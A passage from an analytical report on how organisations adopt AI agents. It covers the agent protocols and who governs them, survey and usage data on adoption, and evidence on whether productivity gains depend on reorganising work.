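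The protocol does not pass on how the other firm has organised its work. An agent cannot see the reasoning or tools of another agent it hires. Suppose an insurer connects to a repair firm whose agent approves small jobs without asking anyone. The insurer sees quick approvals, but cannot tell from them who used to approve the jobs or who checks them now. To copy the arrangement, it would have to learn about it another way, such as by talking to the repair firm's managers. The software and the reorganisation can therefore spread at very different speeds.

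### Rival protocols and who governs them

A firm can use both MCP and A2A, so they do not compete as the standards in the simulation do. Other protocols overlap. Branscombe (2026), in *The protocol proliferation problem*, lists many, including three with the initials ACP. One is IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, another connects coding agents to programming software, and the third, from OpenAI and Stripe, is for shopping. An analyst at the research firm Forrester told her that companies were engaged in a "land grab". She points out that whoever controls how agents find services can also influence which services they find. McKean and colleagues reported a similar suspicion in 2007, that large software companies might move between standards bodies to keep any one body from favouring a competitor.

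The Linux Foundation, which hosts widely used open-source software, created the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 to give some of these projects a neutral home. At its launch, it received MCP from Anthropic and contributions from OpenAI and the payments company Block (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). A2A joined in August 2026. The foundation's *Projects* now also lists Skills, a format for giving agents reusable instructions, which had drawn some attention away from MCP.

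The AAIF's neutrality does not make it independent of the industry. The chair of its governing board, who wrote *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026), is a director at Amazon Web Services, which sells computing power for running agents. Members and a technical committee also have a say, so no single company can easily redesign a protocol to suit itself. Firms that use agents have less obvious influence than firms that sell them, though the Royal Bank of Canada joined as a member in the third quarter of 2026.

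Some programmers thought Anthropic had given MCP away too soon. One commenter, quoted by InfoQ (2025), contrasted it with Kubernetes, a system for running software on many computers. Google had already proved Kubernetes in use before it became the basis of a foundation. Later events partly support this objection. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes the July 2026 version of MCP as a break with the standard people had known. A2A has changed almost as much. Ghumare writes in *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1* that nearly everything in the 2025 guides, including his own, is now wrong in its details. The simulation treats a standard as either existing or not, but a firm that adopted MCP or A2A early has already had to redo some of its work.

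It is hard to tell how widely firms use the protocols. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) counts more than 150 organisations that back A2A, and the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) had 305 members by October. Backing a protocol or joining a foundation takes much less work than rebuilding a purchasing system around the protocol. According to a caption in Rijo's article, only 5 of 22 AI firms use A2A, although such a small count depends heavily on which firms are included.

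Use of MCP has grown. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that agents called tools through OpenAI 98 times as often in August as in January. However, this measures activity, and a few busy companies could account for much of it.

The Agentic AI Foundation's case study *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* shows how far agents still are from the open systems that FIPA's members hoped for. The data company Eon used A2A to connect three specialised agents, all its own. An Eon employee says the company would choose the protocol again, but found that it did not carry the identity of the person making the request. This gap would be more serious between companies. Trent (2026), in *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not*, considers it the main unsettled problem, because a system that receives a request through several agents has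 to know on whose authority it is acting. KIR's agents had the same problem in the early 2000s, but the three insurers involved could simply agree on a solution.

### Fashion and promises

Agents became fashionable around 1994. That year the research firm Ovum published *Intelligent agents: the new revolution in software*, which Nwana and Ndumu said "wildly speculated" about the size of the market by 2000. Over the next two years, the computing press published more and more articles about agents, while interest in the web also grew. About five years after the Ovum report, Nwana and Ndumu thought researchers had mostly consolidated earlier work and still had not solved the problems that kept agents from working together outside the laboratory.

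By 2007 researchers disagreed about whether agents had come into wide use. Hendler (2007), in *Where Are All the Intelligent Agents?*, wrote that there had been much research and talk but few real-world implementations. McBurney and Luck (2007) replied in the same magazine, in *The Agents Are All Busy Doing Stuff!*, that agent technologies were pervasive. Yet both had worked on the simulation paper, which appeared that summer and described only a small number of commercial applications. Both statements can be true if many products used techniques from agent research without being called agents.

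In 1997, the information-systems researchers Burton Swanson and Neil Ramiller offered a general account of technology fashions. They argued that vendors, consultants, journalists and early users together create an "organising vision", a shared idea of how organisations could use a technology. The vision helps people make sense of something new, gives managers a respectable reason to adopt it and attracts money and skills, all of which can happen before anyone knows whether the technology works. One example is the personal agent that books a trip, an idea that has survived for about 30 years while the technology meant to achieve it has changed almost completely.

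An organising vision can usefully speed up adoption by encouraging suppliers to make tools before there are many customers. It can also lead firms to adopt a technology mainly because others have. If ten banks introduce agents in the same month, it is difficult to tell from outside whether they all saw the same good evidence or nine of them copied the first.

A popular label also gives sellers a reason to use it for older products. In June 2025 the research firm Gartner called this "agent washing" and estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents really did so. The boundary between agents and other software is uncertain because definitions of an agent differ. In a harmless example of renaming, the Agentic AI Foundation's website announces that Envoy AI Gateway, a program that directs traffic to AI models and tools, is now called Agent Router. The new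 name describes a real use, but a survey that counted products with "agent" in their names would record one more, even if the code had not changed.

Fashion can also produce a dip in adoption that looks like failure. Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, describe use at time *t* as the sum of a novelty effect that fades and a usefulness effect that grows:

A(t) = N₀e^(−αt) + U(1 − e^(−βt))

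Here N₀ is the share of users whom novelty attracts at the start, U is the share who will eventually find the technology useful, and α and β are the rates of the two processes. Suppose novelty attracts 40% of firms and fades at a rate of 0.5 a year, while 60% will eventually find agents useful, at a rate of 0.1 a year. Use falls from 40% to about 25% after three years, when an observer would probably call agents a fad. It then climbs to 38% after ten years and continues towards 60%.

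The formula was tested mainly on artificial data, so it illustrates a possible path and does not show that agents follow it. MCP's short history roughly fits that path. Willison (2026), in *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)*, recalls a huge burst of interest during 2025, after which programmers noticed that an agent with command-line access could do most of the same things more flexibly. He returned to MCP in 2026 because it is easier to audit and control, and because the new version is simpler to build with. This is one programmer's experience, but his reasons for returning concern usefulness, not novelty.

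### Does diffusion research favour adoption?

Much of the research on agents is open to Rogers's criticism of pro-innovation bias, the assumption that an innovation ought to spread. Serenko and Detlor treated slow adoption as a problem to solve. McKean and colleagues set out to understand "barriers" to adoption, in a project that aimed, among other things, to promote agents to industry. Their simulation cannot represent failure, because every run continues until all 50 firms have fully adopted agents, and no firm can then give them up.

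The paper is more balanced than the simulation. It says that a firm without a pressing need may do better to wait, and that suppliers may make unwarranted claims about a technology. It treats the telephone companies' caution as a response to real risks. Its source of funding doesn't make any of its explanations false. Someone who thinks agents are harmful also needs to know whether standards or powerful customers make agents spread faster.

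Researchers can correct much of the bias through what they choose to study. Rogers recommended investigating innovations while they are still spreading, before anyone knows which will succeed, and paying attention to those that people reject, abandon or alter. For agents, this would mean interviewing firms that tried A2A and dropped it as well as firms like Eon that kept it. It would also mean asking what the refusers did instead. A table of adopters doesn't show whether a company that ignored FIPA's language in 2000 was badly informed or correctly judged that the standard was not worth adopting.

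The opposite bias is also possible. Someone who concluded in 2007 that companies had rejected agents for good was wrong if the language-model agents of 2026 are the same innovation, but right about the agents of that time if the newer ones are a different innovation under an old name. Rogers's definition does not settle the question, because it depends on what adopters perceive as new. Most people now deciding whether to buy an agent have probably never heard of FIPA or KIR, and for them the innovation began around 2025.

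## How far organisations have adopted agents

One survey from late 2025 found that 18% of American firms used AI, and another found that 78% of American workers were employed by firms that used it. Both can be right, because they measure different things. Figures on agents are scarcer, and most come from companies that sell agents or advice about them. Official statisticians mostly ask about AI in general, so their results give only a rough upper limit on how many firms use agents.

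### Why the estimates differ

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three American surveys. The Census Bureau, which surveys businesses of all sizes, found that 18% used AI in December 2025. A survey of individuals found that about 41% of the labour force used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, for work. A survey of senior executives put adoption at 78%, but it weighted each firm by its number of employees, so a firm with 1,000 employees counted 100 times as much as one with ten.

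Weighting firms by employment greatly raises the estimated rate of AI use because most firms are tiny but most people work for bigger ones. Firms with 250 or more employees are the most likely to use AI, and they make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers.

A hypothetical group of 100 firms shows how far the figures can diverge. Ninety have 10 employees each and ten have 210 each, for a total of 3,000. Every firm has 15 business functions, such as sales or accounting. Twelve small firms and six large ones use AI, each in three functions. Half of the staff at these 18 firms use it. At the other firms, a tenth of the staff use it on their own initiative. Two of the large firms also use agents, each in one function, where 30 people work with them.

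| What is counted | AI | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use it | 18% | 2% |
| Employees whose firm uses it | 46% | 14% |
| Employees who use it themselves | 28% | 2% |
| Business functions that use it | 3.6% | 0.1% |

Someone who wanted agents to look common could quote the 14%, and someone who wanted them to look rare could quote the 0.1%.

The wording of the question can matter almost as much. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". It then changed the wording to "any of its business functions", so a firm that used AI only for marketing could answer yes. The measured rate rose from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). The main European survey lists eight AI technologies. From the pattern of answers in Europe, the St. Louis Fed estimated that about 34% of American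 firms were using AI for some purpose in early 2025. That is twice the rate the Census Bureau found months later with its new question, perhaps because managers don't remember all the AI they use unless they see a list.

Comparisons between countries are risky. According to Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026), 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. That looks slightly higher than the American rate, yet surveys of workers show more use in the United States than in Europe.

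The U.S. Census Bureau changed its question about businesses' use of AI again on 19 October 2026. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, reports that an executive order led the Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. A shopkeeper with a simple chatbot may hesitate to say the business uses super intelligence, so if the reported adoption rate dips in late 2026, the new wording will be one possible reason.

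Payment records do not depend on how a survey question is worded. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* argues that the old Census question missed firms that used AI in finance, sales and customer service. Ramp sells payment cards and expense software to companies, so it can see what its customers buy. In its data, more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product or service by September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). But firms that choose Ramp may be unusually keen on new software. Payment records also miss free tools and do not show whether anyone uses what the firm has bought.

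Survey results also depend on who answers. Allen notes that respondents for 10% to 11% of businesses in the Census survey did not know whether the business used AI. Senior executives probably know more about company-wide purchases, but they may also feel pressure to present AI as an efficiency measure.

Few surveys separate agents from other AI. The Census question listed "virtual agents", machine learning and voice recognition as examples of AI, so a yes could refer to any of them. Of the managers surveyed by Wiles and colleagues, 23% said their organisation listed agents on a chart. That is higher than the share of American firms that reported using any AI that winter, so it does not describe a typical business.

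Castellacci recommends counting applications instead of firms, which would help measure adoption. The American federal government already keeps an inventory of its AI applications, with 3,611 reported uses. An inventory could also record which applications are agents and what each is allowed to decide, details that firms cannot give in answer to a yes-or-no question.

### The Census Bureau's detailed questions

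The Census Bureau added more detailed questions about AI to its regular survey for about three months from November 2025. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed about 117,000 responses from a sample of roughly 1.2 million businesses. The survey is by far the largest discussed here and covers every sector except farming.

The response rate was only about 10%. With so many responses, chance alone would move the main result by a fraction of a percentage point, but the businesses that did not reply could move it much more. For example, if 18% of the businesses that replied use AI and 25% of the others do, the true figure is about 24%. If 15% of the others do, it is about 15%. Statisticians can adjust for known differences between the two groups, such as business size, but it is harder to adjust for a reluctance to fill in forms, which may be related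 to whether a business uses AI.

In the survey, 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, or 32% when weighted by employment. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, the share was 50% to 60%. Of the firms that used AI, 57% did so in three or fewer of the 15 functions on the Bureau's list. The most common functions were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Two-thirds said AI only helped people with their tasks and did not replace any of those tasks.

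The researchers also asked about workers' own tasks, such as writing or searching for information, and found that workers used AI for these in 23% of firms. Only 18% of firms used AI in a business function, so at least 5% of all firms had workers who used AI for tasks but did not use it in any business function. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also reports the reverse case, in which a firm uses AI in a function but no worker uses it for a task. Software that answers customers by itself might explain such cases. A survey at one point in time cannot show which kind of use came first, or whether firms whose staff use AI will ever adopt it officially.

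According to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026), 2.0% of firms reported that AI had reduced their employment over the previous six months, 2.3% reported an increase and 95.7% reported no change. These are probably percentages of the firms that use AI, in which case the firms that cut jobs made up about 0.4% of all businesses. When the Bureau asked the same question two years earlier, 5.4% reported an increase or a decrease, at a time when only about 5% of all firms used AI.

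Job cuts were more common in firms that used AI in more functions or had invested more in changing their operations for it. Workers' use of AI for their own tasks had no significant link with cuts once the researchers controlled for both factors. This fits the idea that personal use mostly leaves the division of work unchanged, while use by the organisation can change it. It does not prove the idea, because managers who were already planning to cut jobs might introduce AI in many departments at the same time.

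Adoption has grown since then. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the rate at between 17% and 20% from December to early May. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis of the Bureau's data by the consultancy Kent Applied, gives 24.6% for the two weeks to 4 October. Bonney and colleagues report that businesses' answers in April pointed to about 22% by autumn, which was slightly too low.

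In the October data, AI use was lowest among firms with five to nine employees. Willison averaged the six most recent surveys and found that 21.1% of these firms used AI, compared with 23.3% of firms with one to four employees and 40.7% of firms with 250 or more. A person who runs a business alone or nearly alone can adopt AI without persuading anyone, which may help to explain why the smallest firms were slightly ahead of the next size up.

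AI can also be widely adopted but lightly used. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. The ONS, Britain's statistics office, found in June 2026 that 35% of British businesses with at least ten employees used AI, about three times the share in late 2023. Only 10% of the businesses using AI said they used it extensively.

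### AI that employees find for themselves

Managers do not always decide whether their staff use AI. The ONS found that 55% of British workers used AI for work or education, while 35% of businesses reported using it. Much of the gap could come from what each survey counts, so it is not a reliable measure of secret use. The workers' figure includes self-employed people and use for education, and large firms, which adopt AI more often, employ many of the workers.

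American researchers have become more sceptical that secret use explains the gap between the AI use reported by American workers and by firms. The St. Louis Fed thinks the gap mostly comes from the narrow wording of the Census question. Allen also doubts that unofficial use is still a major cause, since so many executives now report that their firms use AI, but he considers such use a real problem for organisations.

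A better approach is to ask employees where their tools came from. *Low Barriers, High Stakes* (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked nearly 10,000 German employees this in the second half of 2024. It found that 64% used AI at work, though only 20% used it frequently. Only about a third of users said their employer had introduced the AI tool they considered most important, which means that roughly four in ten German employees relied mainly on a tool their employer had not introduced.

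Managers may know about informal use and be happy with it, for example when a whole team uses a free translation program. The survey also defined AI broadly, including speech recognition and some robots, and took place before agents such as Codex were available.

Employees whose main tool came from the employer used AI more often, received more training and reported larger gains in productivity. They also faced more supervision by AI. However, official adoption did not increase the share of employees who used AI. Arntz and colleagues conclude that informal adoption leads many employees to use AI lightly, while adoption by employers integrates it more deeply into work. The differences could also arise because employers buy tools mainly for staff who would have used them heavily anyway.

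Employee surveys and firm surveys can therefore measure different events. Four in ten German employees may have changed how they do their own jobs without any change in who can approve what. If a firm then buys a tool and trains people to use it, a firm survey will newly count it as an adopter, but the number of users may hardly change.

Unofficial use is probably less common for agents than for chatbots. Anyone can paste a paragraph into a chatbot, but an agent that issues refunds or updates customer records needs access to the firm's systems, which the firm normally controls. A programmer with a coding agent on a laptop is a likely exception. This is only a guess, because the German, British and American surveys did not measure unofficial use of agents separately.

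### Large companies and agents

In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August by the consulting firm McKinsey, 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue said they were scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% the year before (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026). Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%.

Respondents could report that their company was "scaling" agents on the basis of one successful function, so these results cannot show that 40% of large companies have reorganised around agents. "Scaling" suggests more than a trial, but respondents may have interpreted the word differently. The percentages also count respondents, who described their own employers, rather than companies. Some of the increase could come from relabelling, since vendors have been calling more of their products agents. McKinsey advises companies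 on AI, so it has an interest in the subject, though some of its findings are unfavourable to AI.

The difference between large and small organisations is harder to dismiss, because if respondents had simply become more willing to use the word "agent", the share should have risen among smaller organisations too. Large companies may have more repetitive work to delegate, or more money and specialists to set agents up. They also have more functions and so more chances to answer yes, which can explain why their share is higher but not why it grew so much in one year.

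About a fifth of all respondents, and 31% of those at large organisations, said their employers were scaling coding agents. Nearly a third said their organisation had decided not to buy software because it could build its own with such tools. This can change a firm's external relations as well as its programming, because the firm takes on work that a supplier would have done. A survey that asked only whether a firm had bought agents would not capture this change.

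Financial results have lagged behind adoption. Only 37% of respondents attributed any of their organisation's operating earnings to AI, about the same share as in 2025, yet 80% said AI had made them personally more productive. People may overestimate their own gains, and whether those gains raise a firm's earnings can also depend on how it organises the rest of the work.

### OpenAI's usage records

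OpenAI's two studies use records of what people did with its products, so they do not depend on anyone's memory. But OpenAI employed or paid all the researchers, and the records cover only its own products.

Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, studied ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that organisations buy and manage centrally. They measured its output in tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Output grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and nearly fourfold among organisations that already had the product at the start.

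About half the growth therefore came from existing customers. If total output in June 2025 was 100, it was 700 in March 2026, an increase of 600. Existing customers' output rose from 100 to nearly 400, which accounts for nearly 300 of that increase. Organisations that joined after June produced the rest, slightly more than 300.

The half of the growth that came from newcomers is diffusion. The other half looks like assimilation, but output is an imperfect measure of that, because it could also rise if the same employees asked for longer documents or a new model gave longer answers. Most of the growth came from ordinary ChatGPT, not from agents. The study therefore shows that organisations used AI much more after adopting it, but not that they delegated more decisions to it.

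Data on Codex use give a better view of agents. Johnston and colleagues compared people with personal accounts, people with accounts from their organisations, and OpenAI staff, using figures for periods ending in June 2026.

| | Personal accounts | Organisational accounts | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex | Under 1% | 17.3% | Almost all |
| Codex's share of output tokens from Codex and ChatGPT | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
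| Codex users who used saved instructions ("skills") in a week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once in a week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |

The 63.3% comes from a minority of people at these organisations, since fewer than one in five used Codex at all. Agents produce far more text than chatbots, so a few heavy users can dominate the total. If one engineer in a group of ten produces 9,000 tokens with Codex and the other nine produce 100 each with ChatGPT, Codex accounts for 91% of the tokens even though only one engineer uses it. In the actual data for engineers outside OpenAI, Codex produced 88.3% of their combined output, but the average engineer got only 26.8% of their own output from it.

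People are also giving Codex longer jobs. The researchers used a language model to estimate how long an experienced person would need for each request from a small sample of personal accounts. The share of users who made at least one request estimated to take eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. These estimates do not measure how often Codex did the work well.

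### Does the organisation matter more than the model?

Johnston and colleagues reasonably conclude that adoption depends on context as well as on what the model can do. That context includes access to files, managers' expectations, workers' skills and ways of reviewing the output. They argue that if only the model's capabilities mattered, people would use it in similar ways wherever it was available, but use differs greatly between the three groups.

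All three groups had access to much the same technology, so comparing them cannot show how much difference a better or worse model would make, or whether the organisation matters more than the model. Changes over time suggest that the product matters a great deal. In January 2026, OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff made almost no use of Codex. By early April it produced about 20% of their output, and within another month about 75%. Their employer stayed the same, but OpenAI ran training sessions during this period and Codex also improved, so the effects of the training and the better product are hard to separate.

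Chatterji and colleagues similarly found that use of ChatGPT Enterprise accelerated in early 2026 among all groups of customers, regardless of when they had adopted it. Hundreds of organisations are unlikely to have reorganised in the same few weeks. The researchers think the cause affected customers generally, possibly better models or new features.

The people in the three groups also differ. Personal accounts include students and people planning holidays, who have little reason to use a coding agent, while many OpenAI employees build AI. Firms that buy agents also tend to be larger. Among American public companies, the median ChatGPT Enterprise customer had 2,934 employees, compared with 424 for non-customers. Some of the gap in Codex use therefore reflects who chose to be in each group.

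Based on the shares in the table, the average Codex user with a personal account produced at least 20 times as much text on Codex as the average active user in that group did on ChatGPT. For organisational accounts, the ratio was about ten. Organisations therefore stand out mainly because more of their people use Codex. Their Codex users are not much more likely than users with personal accounts to save instructions for reuse, and are slightly less likely to run several agents at once. If belonging to an organisation usually led people to redesign their work around agents, these figures should differ more, but only OpenAI's staff clearly work in a different way.

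OpenAI's staff also have no limit on how much AI they use. Elsewhere, about a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said that operating costs had constrained their organisation's use of AI. It is debatable whether this counts as a difference in organisation, because managers set spending limits but can raise them without changing how work is divided.

OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Customers who blame their own habits for disappointing results may add more training and licences instead of asking for a better or cheaper product. The 99.8% also partly reflects loyalty, since OpenAI's employees would naturally use their own company's agent. The researchers acknowledge that OpenAI is unusual and describe it as a view of what use may look like when there are few obstacles. OpenAI's data cannot show whether other companies will follow.

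Research from outside the AI companies gives the organisational explanation some support. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) used surveys of workers and firms in the United States and Europe and found that AI adoption was closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage workers to use AI. But differences in the workers and in the mix of firms also explained an important share of the gaps in adoption between countries. In Germany, Arntz and colleagues found that employees' skills mattered more for AI use than workplace characteristics. Neither study was about agents specifically, and well-managed firms may attract people who would have used AI anyway.

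The evidence suggests that access to a good model is not enough to make people use an agent, and that an employer can probably increase its use through training, permissions and money. How this compares with the effect of a better model is still unknown. To compare the two, a large company could give every department the same agent and budget, then choose at random which departments also receive training and new rules for reviewing work. It could make a separate random selection of departments to receive a better model.

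## Whether the gains depend on reorganising work

McKinsey's survey results suggest that firms can use AI heavily without earning much from it. A common explanation is that agents pay off only when firms reorganise work around them.

In a hypothetical example, an insurance office settles 1,000 claims a week, and its managers are deciding whether to adopt an agent, redesign the process, or do both.

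| Claims settled per week | Old process | New process |
|---|---|---|
| Without the agent | 1,000 | 1,030 |
| With the agent | 1,050 | 1,200 |

The agent raises output by 50 claims a week under the old process and by 170 under the new one. The redesign is therefore a complementary change, meaning one that raises the value of a technology. The agent helps a little even without the redesign, so the gain is larger with the redesign but doesn't wholly depend on it. To show this, a researcher needs to know output with and without the agent under both processes. Studies of agents seldom report more than two of these four numbers.

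### Electric motors and computers

The economic historian Paul David described the best-known precedent in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a typical 1880s factory, one large steam engine turned a long overhead shaft, which drove the machines through belts. The first factories to electrify often replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shaft and belts, which saved some power and changed little else. The larger gains came when firms gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others.

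Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors drove only about half of American factory machinery by 1920, and the big rise in manufacturing productivity came in the 1920s. The need to reorganise factories was one cause of the delay. Electricity was also more expensive at first, and owners had good reason to keep using old factories that still worked.

Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology, meaning it has many uses, keeps improving, and prompts further innovation in the industries that use it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet in this respect.

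In 2002 Timothy Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt tested a similar idea about computers, using data on several hundred large American firms. They found that computers contributed more to output in firms that also had skilled staff and gave employees more say over their own work. Their data included firms in all four cells of the table, but the firms had chosen which cell they were in. Good managers may have bought computers, hired skilled people and delegated decisions, and their firms might have done well for other reasons.

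### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson later explained why a useful technology can seem to make firms less productive at first. Firms invest in new processes and training, but national statistics and company accounts mostly do not count these as output. Measured productivity therefore dips and then rises, roughly in a J shape.

Suppose the insurance office has 100 employees, each of whom settles 10 claims a week. For the first year, the office takes 10 of them off claims to redesign the process around the agent. They return to claims in year two, when the office starts using the new process. The new process will last five years.

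| | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims settled per week | 1,000 | 900 | 1,200 |
| Measured output per employee | 10 | 9 | 12 |
| Output per employee, counting the redesign | 10 | 10 | 11.8 |

The bottom row includes the redesign as output, valued at the 100 claims a week that went unsettled for a year. By that measure, productivity never fell, because the ten employees were producing a new process instead of settled claims. From year two, the office uses up a fifth of that investment each year, equivalent to 20 claims a week, so the true gain is 18% rather than the measured 20%. Measured productivity is therefore too low in the first year and slightly too high afterwards.

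Some losses may be real, however. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied American manufacturers using Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021, and report causal evidence that using AI in production lowered productivity and profits in the short run, before longer-term gains. Stocks of half-finished goods also rose, which suggests that production was disrupted. Older businesses suffered most, which fits the history of electrification, since they have more existing arrangements to change. But the data predate the spread of language-model agents.

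Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, used job descriptions to estimate the unmeasured investment in firms' "organisation capital", the lasting, firm-specific know-how that people acquire by doing the work. They found that the productivity gains from AI came from jobs that required AI skills and built up this know-how. A job description is only an indirect record of what someone does, but this evidence is closer to the J-curve's mechanism than a comparison of firms that use AI with firms that do not.

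The J-curve is hard to apply in practice because a failing project looks much like one that has yet to produce gains. Managers whose output has fallen can always say they are at the bottom of the curve. One way to check is to ask what the firm has built in the meantime. The insurance office should at least be able to show its new rules, test cases and training records.

Average gains so far look modest. Castellacci lists research on European and American firms from 2019 to 2024 in which adopting AI raised labour productivity by about 4%. The gains were concentrated in large firms and came from more capital per worker. This average combines firms that reorganised with firms that did not, so it is weak evidence on whether reorganising matters.

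### E-mail and meetings

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether giving individual employees an AI tool achieves anything when their work has not been reorganised. The tool was Microsoft 365 Copilot, which was then more an assistant than an agent. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms gave it to about half of 7,137 employees, randomly selected, and the researchers tracked everyone's use of e-mail, documents and meetings for six months.

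Employees who received Copilot through the lottery spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on e-mail than those who did not. Many of them seldom used it, so the researchers also estimated the effect on people who used it in at least half the weeks. These users saved 3.6 hours a week, or 31% of the time an average participant had spent on e-mail. They also seem to have finished documents somewhat faster. But the time they spent in meetings did not change significantly, even though that was where they were most likely to use Copilot.

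Dillon and colleagues suggest that people can change how they handle e-mail on their own, but need their colleagues' cooperation to change meetings. The companion paper *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) offers another explanation. Automatic notes and summaries could make meetings more useful, and employees may respond by doing more of their work in them. The tool would then be helping employees without freeing any of their time.

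The experiment could not settle whether the gains depend on reorganising work because it did not randomise reorganisation. No team received both the tool and a new way of running meetings. Firms could buy only 300 licences each, and the median participant had one close colleague with access. Employees with more such colleagues behaved much the same as the others, so a few extra licences in a team were apparently not enough to change how it worked.

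Copilot use varied widely between firms. The average participant with access used it in 6.3% of weeks in one firm and 75% in another. A person's firm explained about 26% of the variation in use, compared with 12% for how they had worked before. Differences in training and management are plausible reasons, but the researchers did not observe either.

### Programmers who wrote more than colleagues could review

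*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output within a year, measured by accepted pull requests per engineer. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. Records of 802 developers show that the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

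Little changed when the target was announced. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. The researchers compared each developer's change in output with that of colleagues in the same months, and their preferred estimate is that AI raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026 for all developers at once, and better AI models could have caused anywhere from none to all of it.

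The immediate gain of 12% is evidence against the strong claim that gains require reorganising work, because developers got it just by starting to use the tools. It is less clear why output kept growing, though developers may have become better at using AI or rearranged their own work. Heavy users roughly tripled their output while light users gained nothing, but productive developers may also have used AI more.

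The company reorganised how it checked code. It had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from 19% to 84%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Late in the period, the company also began to approve some changes automatically, which was an organisational innovation because a colleague used to make that decision.

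Automated review overtook human review within months of the announcement, well before output doubled, which fits the idea that reorganising made the later gains possible. But the switch to automated review affected all developers at about the same time, so He and colleagues had no comparison group. They also could not tell how valuable the extra code was. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which suggests quality did not collapse, but this measure misses many defects.

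AI raised output by about 44% in projects the company had started since 2022. In older projects the estimated gain was only 12%, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The newer projects may have gained more because they had fewer old arrangements to work around, but they also used more modern technology, which could explain the difference instead.

### Why more code does not mean as much more software

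In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the gains in programming carries through to finished products. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active a year earlier. They looked at three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that a developer supervises while they work, and agents that work alone until they finish.

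With all three, developers made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes) as they would have without AI. They also submitted 2.5 times as many pull requests, worked on 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases. The number of new apps generally rose in four large app stores, but total use of new apps did not rise.

The researchers explain this pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with further effort, such as review. If the earlier output grows by a factor *A* and the further effort stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor *G*:

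G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is how strongly the stage depends on the earlier output, and σ is how easily that output can replace further effort. The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, a low value that makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by only 21%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. But if the amount of review also doubles, output doubles.

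This supports reorganising, since a firm could move some programmers from writing code to reviewing it. It also supports waiting for better AI, because an agent that could review code reliably would remove the same bottleneck. The estimates cannot show which would work better. They cover individuals working on public projects, some of whom presumably have no organisation to rearrange, and leave out most software companies write for their own use. The matching makes it less likely that the estimates reflect developers adopting AI just as they became busier but, unlike random assignment, it cannot rule this out.

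Randomised trials of coding agents have become harder to run. In early 2025, the research group METR found that AI made experienced open-source programmers 19% slower. When METR (2026) tried again, more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so the trial probably missed some of those who would have benefited most. METR also had trouble timing people who ran several agents at once. It thinks programmers were probably benefiting more from AI by early 2026, but considers its new data too unreliable to show how much more.

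### Chains of tasks

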